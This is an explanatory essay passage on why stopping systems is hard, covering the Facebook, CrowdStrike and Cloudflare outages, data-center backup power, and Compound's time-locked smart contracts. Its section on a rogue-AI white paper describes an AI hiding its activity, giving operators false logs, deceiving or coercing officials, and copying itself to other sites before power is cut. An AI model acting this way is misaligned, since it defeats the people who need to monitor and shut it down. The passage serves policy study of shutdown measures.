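The hackers also attacked two plants that produce both heat and electricity. At the larger one, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, security software stopped the file-destroying program after it had started on more than 100 computers. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the hackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The plant's operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and the homes kept their heating.

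The hackers reached the smaller plant through a private section of a mobile phone network, where a configuration mistake let any device communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that the same configuration was common in Poland. A closed network, such as the one Britain's meters rely on, keeps most attackers out, but its devices still need to check who is sending each command in case an attacker gets in.

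### A switch for attackers or no switch at all

An attacker who takes over a central off-switch can cut power to every home at once. An attack that makes wind farms unreachable creates the opposite risk, because the operator may be unable to shut them down, but only at the sites the attacker has damaged.

In an electricity grid, a false stop is usually worse than a missed stop because many people depend on the supply and restarting is difficult. Missed stops become more serious as wind and solar farms supply more of the power. Losing contact with thirty farms was tolerable in Poland, but if a grid lost contact with thousands on a sunny day with low demand, it might have more power than it could use and no quick way to reduce it.

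An attacker can also cut the power remotely and then stop operators from restoring it the same way. In December 2015, hackers in Ukraine used the grid companies' own controls to cut off about 225,000 customers, then corrupted the devices that the companies needed to restore power remotely. Crews took several hours to drive to the substations and close the switches by hand, which they could do because the old manual controls were still there.

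A farm that loses contact could keep running for a few hours and then reduce its output to a level the grid operator had chosen in advance. The operator would get back some control without sending a command. But if every farm followed the same timetable, an attacker who cut all their links would know exactly when the grid would lose that power. Giving each farm a different delay would spread out the loss and give other power stations time to make up for it.

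## Cloud operators locked out by their own security

When Facebook disappeared from the internet on October 4, 2021, its engineers had to travel to their equipment, as the Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 had done. The Ukrainian crews could work the switches as soon as they reached the substations, but Facebook had made its buildings hard to enter and the routers inside hard to change.

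A mistake took Facebook offline that day, and the security measures obstructed the repair rather than a deliberate shutdown. The case is still relevant to shutdown because repairing a system and shutting it down usually require the same access. An engineer who can't get into a router to fix it can't shut it down either, except by cutting its power.

### How Facebook went offline

Facebook's data centers exchange data over a private fiber-optic network that the company calls its backbone. In a post the day after the failure, Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, explained that a command sent during routine maintenance had taken down every connection in the backbone. The command was meant only to assess the network's capacity. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to catch mistakes, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

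A protective rule then made the outage worse. Name servers translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a computer. Other networks find the name servers through announcements in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share the addresses they can reach. Facebook had programmed its name servers to withdraw their announcements if they lost contact with the data centers. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another site. On October 4 all the sites lost the backbone at once, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements and nobody could reach them, even though they still worked.

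The segments of the Xerox worm eventually followed a similar rule. Such a rule is safe only if the copies seldom lose contact at the same time, but Facebook's sites all depended on one backbone.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx), a post by the network company Cloudflare, gives the timeline as it looked from outside:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
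| About 15:40 | Facebook's network sends out a burst of routing changes |
| About 15:50 | The name facebook.com stops working |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare notices that the routes to Facebook's name servers have gone |
| About 21:00 | Routing activity from Facebook resumes |
| 21:20 | The name facebook.com works again |
| 21:28 | Facebook appears to be reconnected |

The name was therefore missing for about five and a half hours. WhatsApp and Instagram, which Facebook owns, went down as well.

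Facebook's engineers could not use their normal remote access because it ran over the network that had failed. Their *out-of-band access*, a way to reach a system without using its normal network, was also down, and Janardhan's post does not explain why. The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

So the company sent people to the data centers. They needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures, and once inside they had to work on hardware that Facebook had designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. They could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after getting past these protections. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that some employees' digital badges had stopped opening doors and that security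 engineers could not get into server areas. Facebook's account does not mention badges.

Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have endangered everything from electrical systems to caches, so the engineers increased the load gradually. They had practiced this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

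### Was the slower repair worth it?

Janardhan acknowledged that Facebook's protections against intruders had slowed the recovery, but thought "greatly increased day-to-day security" was worth "a slower recovery" from an event that should be rare.

A rough calculation supports this. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million, or about $11 million an hour. The company has not said how much of the delay came from its locks. If they added two hours, and such an outage happens once every ten years, the locks cost about $2.2 million a year in slower repairs. If an intruder who tampered with the routers could do $2 billion of damage, the locks would cover that cost by preventing one such intrusion about every 900 years.

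But this counts only Facebook's losses. In many countries people use WhatsApp instead of text messages, and the outage cut off schools and businesses that relied on it. In APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021), Geoff Huston asked whether Facebook's users, advertisers and shareholders would have chosen the same level of risk as the company did.

The other critics mostly objected to the design that had made the trip necessary, rather than to the security measures. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such consequences, and called Facebook negligent. Johnny Young, a security specialist formerly at IBM, pointed out that on Facebook's own account, a hacker who had breached the network could have taken all of it down with one command. Hardened routers do little against an attacker who can cause the same outage remotely. Young's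 criticism is fair, although the hacker would also have needed permission to send the command, and the audit tool would have had to fail to stop it.

Huston recommended that operators separate the equipment they use to control a service from the service itself, with "separate infrastructure, separate routes, and separate DNS domains" (DNS is the system of name servers). He was responding to Facebook's first, shorter statement, but the advice fits the fuller account at least as well. If the out-of-band network had stayed up, engineers might have repaired the backbone remotely, and Facebook could have kept all its physical security. Janardhan's argument is therefore quite persuasive about the buildings and routers, but it doesn't justify a backup route that failed along with the main one. An independent route also gives attackers another way in, so it needs its own authentication, which must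 keep working when the main network is down.

### Disk encryption after the CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from hackers. The update crashed the computers and left them unable to start normally. CrowdStrike estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

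CrowdStrike couldn't repair these machines with a corrected update because they didn't stay running long enough to receive one. Somebody had to restart each computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the defective file.

Many of the computers used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. BitLocker normally unlocks the disk automatically when the computer starts, but if someone starts the machine in an unusual way, it may require a 48-digit recovery key. This protects the files on a stolen laptop, because a thief trying to read them would also start it in an unusual way. The technicians were starting the computers in much the same way, and without the key BitLocker could not distinguish them from thieves.

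Companies usually store these keys centrally, often on servers that also run Windows. TechTarget reported that some organizations had trouble retrieving their keys because of the outage. If the server that held the keys had crashed and its own disk was encrypted, technicians first needed the key to that disk. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) pointed customers to instructions for BitLocker recovery under several management systems.

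Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, so each technician has 500 to repair. At ten minutes per computer, each technician needs about 83 hours. If finding and typing the disk's recovery key adds five minutes per computer, each needs 125 hours. If there is no key, the technician may have to erase the disk and start again.

On July 20, CrowdStrike published an experimental procedure for organizations without their keys. Microsoft released a tool that automated much of the repair, either from separate startup media or in safe mode. The safe-mode repair required signing in with an account that had administrative rights on that machine, another credential that a company may have locked away or disabled for security.

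Removing the encryption would have been a poor remedy, because it did not cause the outage and companies lose laptops far more often than they suffer a failure like this one. Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, argued that companies should change their recovery procedures to allow for encrypted disks. The organizations that had not planned for this paid for expensive manual repairs. An inexpensive precaution is to keep the keys for the key server on paper, or on a device that doesn't need the company's network.

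### When Cloudflare's kill switch failed

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. On December 5, 2025, a function its engineers use to disable troublesome rules caused an outage. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

That week, researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's filter holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks. To protect customers who used React, engineers began raising the limit on how much it could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, according to Cloudflare (2025). They introduced the change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and since nobody needed the tool at the time, they decided to turn it off.

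The engineers disabled the rule with a kill switch, which makes the filter skip a chosen rule. The switch gets its instructions from a system that reaches every server within seconds. The engineers had used it several times before, and they followed the standard procedure. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking a request or recording it. This rule had an action called "execute", which runs a second set of rules, and nobody had used the kill switch on a rule of this type before.

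The software correctly skipped the rule. But a later step tried to look up results for every "execute" rule and crashed because the skipped rule had none. Visitors to the affected sites received an error instead of a page. The bug had been in the code for many years. A newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this type of bug, kept working.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal at 09:12.

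Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the episode as being burned by a system designed to improve reliability. Emergency functions run so seldom that ordinary use does not test them properly, which was also a problem with the Fire Scout's program for lost contact. The kill switch had worked on other types of rule, but that was hardly evidence that it would work on this one. Trying it once on every type of rule in a test network would probably have exposed the fault.

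Cloudflare has since begun sending most configuration changes to a small part of its network first, with software that reverses them if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from a faulty kill switch but also slows a working one. If a change reaches only 1 percent of servers for the first five minutes, a kill switch that crashes servers would crash only that 1 percent in that time. But if a bad rule was already crashing servers across the network, the other 99 percent would keep crashing for five more minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for avoiding further outages, judged that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. An operator may still want a fast path for emergency stops, and will have to test it more thoroughly than the slow one.

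### Break-glass accounts

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare concluded that in both cases its security systems slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Some of those tools also depended on services that were down. The login page for Cloudflare's customer control panel used Turnstile, the company's check that a visitor is human. When Turnstile failed in the November outage, most customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings.

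A *break-glass account* is an emergency login that skips the normal checks most likely to fail in a crisis. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. An engineer's ordinary login might need a password, an approval on a phone, a company laptop and a central service that confirms their identity. If any of these fails, the engineer is locked out.

This also makes the emergency account attractive to attackers. It usually has broad powers, because nobody can predict what an emergency will require. Anyone who steals its password has fewer other checks to get past. The account often doesn't belong to a particular person, so no owner will notice a strange login.

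Operators therefore keep the credentials offline, for example in sealed envelopes or on small hardware keys in a safe. A password manager is a bad place for the only copy, since it may be down along with everything else. They can also split a password so that any two of three holders can reconstruct it, while one alone learns nothing. Suppose each holder is unreachable in an emergency with probability 10 percent and an attacker has robbed each with probability 1 percent, all independently. Three ways of storing the password compare as follows:

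| Storage | Operators locked out | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 1% |
| Two holders, each with a full copy | 1% | 1.99% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 2.8% | 0.0298% |

The arithmetic and the weakness to shared faults are the same as for sensors that vote on a plant shutdown. If all three holders can be reached only through the company's chat program, an outage that takes down the program locks everyone out.

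Such an account is easy to monitor in ordinary times because nobody should be using it. Operators can treat every login as an alarm and call someone to ask about it. This works less well during an outage, when some logins will be genuine and the monitoring may have failed too. An attacker might cause an outage to get staff to take the credentials out of the safe. Sending the alerts through an outside service helps, as does changing the password after each use.

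Emergency "break-glass" accounts need testing because they can stop working without anyone noticing. Somebody may have changed the login rules, or the person holding the envelope with the account's credentials may have left the company. In a useful test, the people who would be on duty log in while the normal identity service is switched off, then do some actual work. The work is part of the test because the tools they use after logging in may still depend on that service for authorization.

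Cloudflare uses its own security products to protect its internal systems, so a failure of its network can lock out the staff who need to repair it. Before the two outages, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization for 18 important services, and on April 7, 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 staff. These changes should speed up the next repair. But when more people have emergency access, an attacker has more people to trick or bribe, and the company will depend more on monitoring to catch misuse.

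### Software that restarts what an operator has stopped

An engineer with full access may still find it hard to stop a program. Many companies run their services on software such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across large numbers of machines. The operator specifies a target state, such as three running copies of a program. The software repeatedly compares the target with what is running and corrects any difference, starting another copy if one crashes.

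It also starts a replacement if the engineer kills a copy deliberately, because it detects only that two copies are running instead of three. If the engineer kills all three, it starts three more. Forys had the same problem with the Morris worm at Utah, although there the replacements came from other infected machines. To stop the program for good, the engineer has to change the target number of copies from three to zero.

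Even after an engineer sets a service's number of copies to zero, the number may return to three a few minutes later. Companies often store the settings for their services in a central file and run another program that restores any setting that differs from it. To keep the number at zero, the engineer has to change the central file or first suspend the program that enforces it. Some companies also require a second person to approve changes to that file, which slows down an engineer working alone at night.

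If the control software is unreachable, nobody can change the target. The machines generally keep running the copies they already have, and may restart any that crash. This keeps a website up while engineers repair the control software, but it can also leave operators who are locked out of the controls unable to stop those copies.

Something similar prolonged Cloudflare's November outage, though with a file instead of a program. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a database produced a new file every five minutes to help the network recognize automated visitors. After a change to the database's permissions, some of these files were too large, and the software that read them crashed. At first the change had reached only part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led the engineers to suspect an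 attack. Replacing the bad file would not have been enough, since the database would soon have sent out another. At 14:24 UTC the engineers stopped the database from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old one that worked.

Automatic recovery can also spread a failure. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, not any security measure. The defect made the servers that connect users to the service freeze under heavy load. Nearly 14 percent of these servers were already out of service, so each of the others had about 16 percent more work than usual. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved onto them about fifteen hours earlier.

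When servers began to freeze at the busiest time of the American day, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which made those more likely to freeze too. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), citing a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reports that more than 80 percent of the servers eventually stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, each working server would have had at least five times its normal share. Microsoft had divided its network into partitions to contain such failures, but they did not contain this one.

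Restarting the servers didn't help at first. Phones and email programs kept trying to reconnect, and Infoblox measured up to 68 percent more attempts than normal. Each server that came back was immediately overwhelmed and froze again. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. It eventually applied its fix to large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half of a region, which presumably let them share the waiting traffic. According to Infoblox's measurements, recovery began nearly 18 hours after the collapse. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours according to Microsoft's final report, as cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

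## Data centers that keep running when the grid is cut

An engineer who can't log in to a machine can still stop it by cutting its power. Doing this to a whole data center is much harder, because its designers installed batteries and generators to keep it running through power failures. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that if an AI system escaped its operators' control, American authorities could not legally cut its electricity fast enough.

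### From the grid to the generators

Suppose a utility opens the switch that connects a data center to the grid. Within milliseconds, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) starts feeding the servers from batteries. The site's controls then start the diesel generators, often after waiting a few seconds in case the grid comes back. The generators typically need about ten seconds to get up to speed and take over the load within about a minute, and the servers run normally throughout. The batteries usually last at least five minutes, which leaves time to try again if an engine doesn't start.

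A UPS reacts to the voltage coming in from the grid. That voltage disappears in the same way whether a storm brings down a line or an official orders a disconnection, so the UPS keeps the servers running in both cases.

Many sites store enough diesel for one or two days and have contracts for further deliveries. Large generators burn roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 7,000 gallons an hour. A 9,000-gallon tanker truck would have to arrive about every 77 minutes. Authorities who couldn't reach the generators could turn back the tankers, but they would have to wait for the stored fuel to run out.

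Data centers also have spare generators. Suppose a site needs ten, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to start. With exactly ten, the site would be short of power in about 9.6 percent of outages. With twelve, it would be short in about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, if the failures were independent. They may not be, because rapid swings in demand from AI computing wear out batteries, generators and cooling equipment, as Malik (2026) reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*. This wear could leave several units in poor condition at once, but nobody planning a shutdown could rely on enough of them failing together. If a whole site fails, another may take over its work, as Facebook rehearsed in its storm drills.

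### How Virginia's data centers left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The local voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. These figures come from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

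The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load left the grid. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of the load. Some of those controls count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, they keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

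About 70 data centers took part, according to the blog MishTalk, and about 40 did the same in February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported a larger event on July 22, 2026. After a single line failed, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave the grid. Demand fell by a net total of about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of PJM's total.

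Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in Virginia in which backup power kept data centers running without the grid, which is good evidence that it can do so for many sites at once. In a forced shutdown the utility, rather than the data center, would break the connection, but the batteries and generators would work the same way. NERC measured electricity demand rather than computing, so some servers may have gone down unnoticed. But Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility switching to backup power normally "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Savalia adds that designers set their sites to leave the grid readily because moving to batteries costs nothing, while losing servers is very expensive.

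The 2026 event also suggests that disconnecting many data centers at once could endanger other customers. PJM had to cut generation quickly and lower the voltage. An order to disconnect several thousand megawatts would probably have to take effect in stages, with warning to the grid operator.

Regulators are trying to keep data centers connected through brief faults. Texas introduced such requirements in August 2026, and PJM expects national ones in 2027. These rules should make accidental disconnections rarer, but data centers will still have backup power, and the authorities want them to use it in a shortage. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the US Energy Department repeatedly authorized grid operators to push data centers onto their own generators. PJM has proposed a procedure for requiring this when supplies run dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted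 in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Officials can therefore already get data centers off the grid in some circumstances, but only because they expect the sites to keep running.

Some new sites hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would mainly generate their own power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. A small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on backup diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026. To cut the power to such a site from outside, an authority would have to close the gas pipeline and wait for the diesel to run out.

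### Six ways to stop a rogue AI

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
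| Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
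| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the company renting out the space | Many companies have to act, any missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

If each step had a 30 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all six would fail about once in 1,400 attempts. But a capable AI could cause several of the failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, falsifying the monitoring data, or taking over the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard a failure of all the earlier steps as something a hostile AI would try to cause. The Triton hackers posed a similar problem for anyone who calculated a safety system's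 reliability by assuming that faults were random.

The white paper is mainly about a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware the authorities can identify. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't shut the AI down because the license gave the developer no control over the adapted model or the machines it runs on.

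In a far worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power probably wouldn't work if an AI could set itself up elsewhere before anyone could detect it and issue an order.

### What the law allows

American electricity law has no fast procedure for disconnecting an industrial site over what its computers are doing. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules were not written for a facility whose automated activity could suddenly harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but an AI running there could copy itself to another site first.

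The federal government has emergency powers over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to order aging coal plants to stay open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out one of these orders, objecting that the Energy Department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent interventions that the statute did not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

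That case was about keeping a power plant open, so it does not settle whether the department could disconnect a data center. The orders that switch data centers to their generators are a closer precedent, but they are meant to relieve a shortage of electricity. A utility told to cut off a large customer for a different reason might well ask a judge to review the order first, and the customer almost certainly would.

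AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises local governments to make approval of a data center's energy supply conditional on authority to reduce it or temporarily shut it off. The advice concerns heat waves and other threats to residents' electricity supply, but a similar condition could cover a dangerous AI and also require the operator to stop the data center's generators. Such a condition would be much harder to impose on sites that already have approval.

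Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). But Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

### The emergency power-off button

Firefighters faced a similar problem decades ago. Before they spray water or cut into a wall, they need to know that the wiring is dead. If they only trip the main breaker, a UPS may keep the cables in the room live. Many data centers therefore have an emergency power-off button that disconnects the equipment from both the main and backup supplies. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* stresses that the electrical code exists to protect people and property, not mainly to keep computers running.

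EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) says that Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code lets computer rooms use looser wiring methods, for example under a raised floor. In return, the room must have an approved means of disconnecting power to all its electronic equipment and dedicated cooling. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a message on a network operators' mailing list, traces this arrangement to the 1950s, when IBM wanted to use different wiring for its mainframes. Operators who follow the ordinary wiring rules generally don't need an emergency power-off button.

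Operators have good reason to dislike the emergency power-off button, which turns off every server in the area at once, with no time to save data. The button used to be near the exit, and IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) notes that people sometimes mistook it for the one that opens the door. Others pressed it as sabotage, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code*. After years of pressure from the industry, the 2011 code stopped requiring the button at exit doors and let operators put it outside the room.

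The code also has an exception for "critical operations data systems", which must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. These systems can leave out the button if they have smoke detection, suitable fire suppression, safe cabling and an approved procedure for removing power. Qualified staff must always be available to explain the procedure to emergency crews. "Business continuity" could cover almost any commercial data center, though the local authority should approve the classification.

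This exception reduces false stops, and the staff can still shut the room down deliberately, more carefully than someone hitting a button. But an outsider then needs their cooperation, whereas a hard-wired button, like the emergency stops in process plants, would work without it. Even so, each button usually covers only one room or zone, so stopping a large campus could mean pressing dozens of them.

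### Who can pull the plug?

A data center's operator can stop the generators and disconnect the batteries, probably within an hour if trained staff are on site. An outside authority working through the utility can cut only the grid supply. Suppose a court order takes a day to get and the site has two days of fuel. If the order goes to the utility, the servers may run for three days after the decision to stop them, compared with about a day if it goes to the operator and the operator obeys. Colgan and colleagues likewise think the courts are the realistic route if private firms won't act voluntarily, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop".

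Even a day on backup power may give an AI enough time to copy itself elsewhere. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes. The AI would still need suitable computers at the other end, but the short copying time is a strong reason to disconnect the network before the electricity. Cutting grid power alone wouldn't disconnect the network, because the network equipment usually has backup power too.

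An AI may also be running in several places already. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train one. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster ways to shut down data centers may be only "a minor palliative" if an AI's abilities grow quickly.

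A more hopeful essay, *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that energy controls are most relevant where dangerous AI depends on large, visible facilities, such as those that train the leading models. This is persuasive for training, because a run that needs tens of thousands of chips is hard to move, and its operator has less reason to pay for full backup power when the run can resume from a saved copy. Cutting the electricity could work fairly well while a company is training a model, but much less well once copies of the model are running elsewhere.

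Cutting power to a site also does more harm as people come to depend on it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is rapidly coming to rely on AI for its core functions. The Defense Department has called an xAI data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*), so an official who wanted to shut it down might face opposition from the military as well as the company. At the shared data center in the white paper's example, a complete power cut would also stop every other tenant's computers, possibly including those of the hospitals that officials were trying to protect.

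## Programs built so that nobody can stop them

Some software developers have given up the power to stop their own programs. They worry that an attacker could steal an administrator's key or force its holder to use it, or that the holder could abuse it. In October 2024, for example, attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, by taking over devices that held its administrators' keys. Removing the key prevents this kind of attack but also leaves nobody able to stop the program in an emergency.

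### Smart contracts and time locks

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers jointly keep and check. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain. Each computer in the network runs it, and they must agree on the result, so no single operator can switch it off or change what it does. Even its developers can't alter it unless they provided for updates in advance. OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because users don't have to trust anyone, but acknowledges that it makes mistakes hard to fix.

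Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, where people deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest and others borrow it against collateral. Its administrators could at first change the program instantly. In 2019 they added a *time lock*, which holds every change in a public queue for at least two days before it takes effect. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the new code, explained that this gave users time to withdraw their money if a malicious administrator, or somebody with a stolen key, queued a harmful change. But honest administrators who found a serious bug would also have to wait to fix it.

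Compound's developers therefore created a second role, the pause guardian, who could immediately stop new deposits, new loans, transfers and the seizure of collateral. The guardian could not stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money.

In 2020 Compound's developers handed control to the holders of its COMP token, who vote on changes. By 2021 a change had to go through a review period, a vote and the time lock, which together took seven days.

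### The Compound error

Compound rewards its users with COMP tokens. Proposal 62 was meant to let voters set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on September 29, 2021. The new code let some users claim far more than they had earned. The programmer Kurt Barry, quoted by Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, traced the bug to two places where ">" should have been ">=".

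Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that no administrator could turn the payments off, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). The pause guardian had no power over rewards. Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63 to suspend the rewards, but the proposal had to go through the same seven-day process.

At first the loss seemed limited to about 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that paid the rewards. But a reserve was sending more tokens to that contract. On October 3, Leshner reported another 202,472.5 COMP, which brought the total to about $160 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million*.

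Proposal 63 won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221 but never took effect. Its author withdrew it on October 6 because other companies had built services that claimed the rewards automatically, and suspending rewards would have made their customers' transactions fail. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without breaking those services, took effect on October 8, nine days after the error.

Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) gives the final count. Users had returned about 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing, worth roughly $60 million at early October prices. The bug did not put users' deposits at risk.

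A two-day process could have delivered a fix on October 1. By then, users had already received more than $90 million (Morris, 2021, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*), so the fix would have come too late for much of the first batch, but it might have saved most of the second.

The delay still made sense as protection against a hostile update. Users had $18.5 billion on deposit, so an update that stole 1 percent of it would have cost $185 million, about three times as much as the bug. A week's warning would have let many users withdraw their deposits, though not all at once, because borrowers had $7.5 billion of the money.

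A delay also protects only against changes that somebody recognizes as harmful. Several community members had checked Proposal 62, but nobody noticed the bug during the week the proposal spent in the process. The rule therefore did not stop the mistake, and it then held up the correction.

Tally, a newsletter about such votes, suggested a faster procedure for urgent changes that win a larger majority. Proposal 63 received about 87 percent of the vote, so it would have qualified under an 80 percent threshold but not a 90 percent one. Its opponents, none of them attackers, included people who thought uninterrupted service was worth more than the tokens still at risk.

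The delay proved more useful in July 2024. A group led by an investor known as Humpy had bought large numbers of COMP tokens, and it passed a proposal to move $24 million of Compound's funds into a product the group controlled. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Critics called the proposal an attack, while Humpy denied that the arrangement allowed theft. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* reported that Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer before it happened, in return for a new product that would pay COMP holders a share of Compound's reserves.

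### What a pause key brings back

The usual compromise is to delay changes but give a few people a key that can pause the program immediately. Compound has since added a second emergency role, which can cancel a malicious proposal. This power expires unless voters periodically renew it. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Compound* (2026), a group of community members who sign jointly holds both roles.

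A pause key is less dangerous than a key that can rewrite the program, but its holder can still abuse it. OpenZeppelin, which audited Compound, pointed out that the guardian who held the pause key could make risky bets with borrowed money and then, if the bets went bad, pause the process that seizes a losing borrower's collateral. After the audit, Compound took away the guardian's power to lift a pause. Only an administrator could lift one, after the time lock, so a mistaken or malicious pause would last at least two days.

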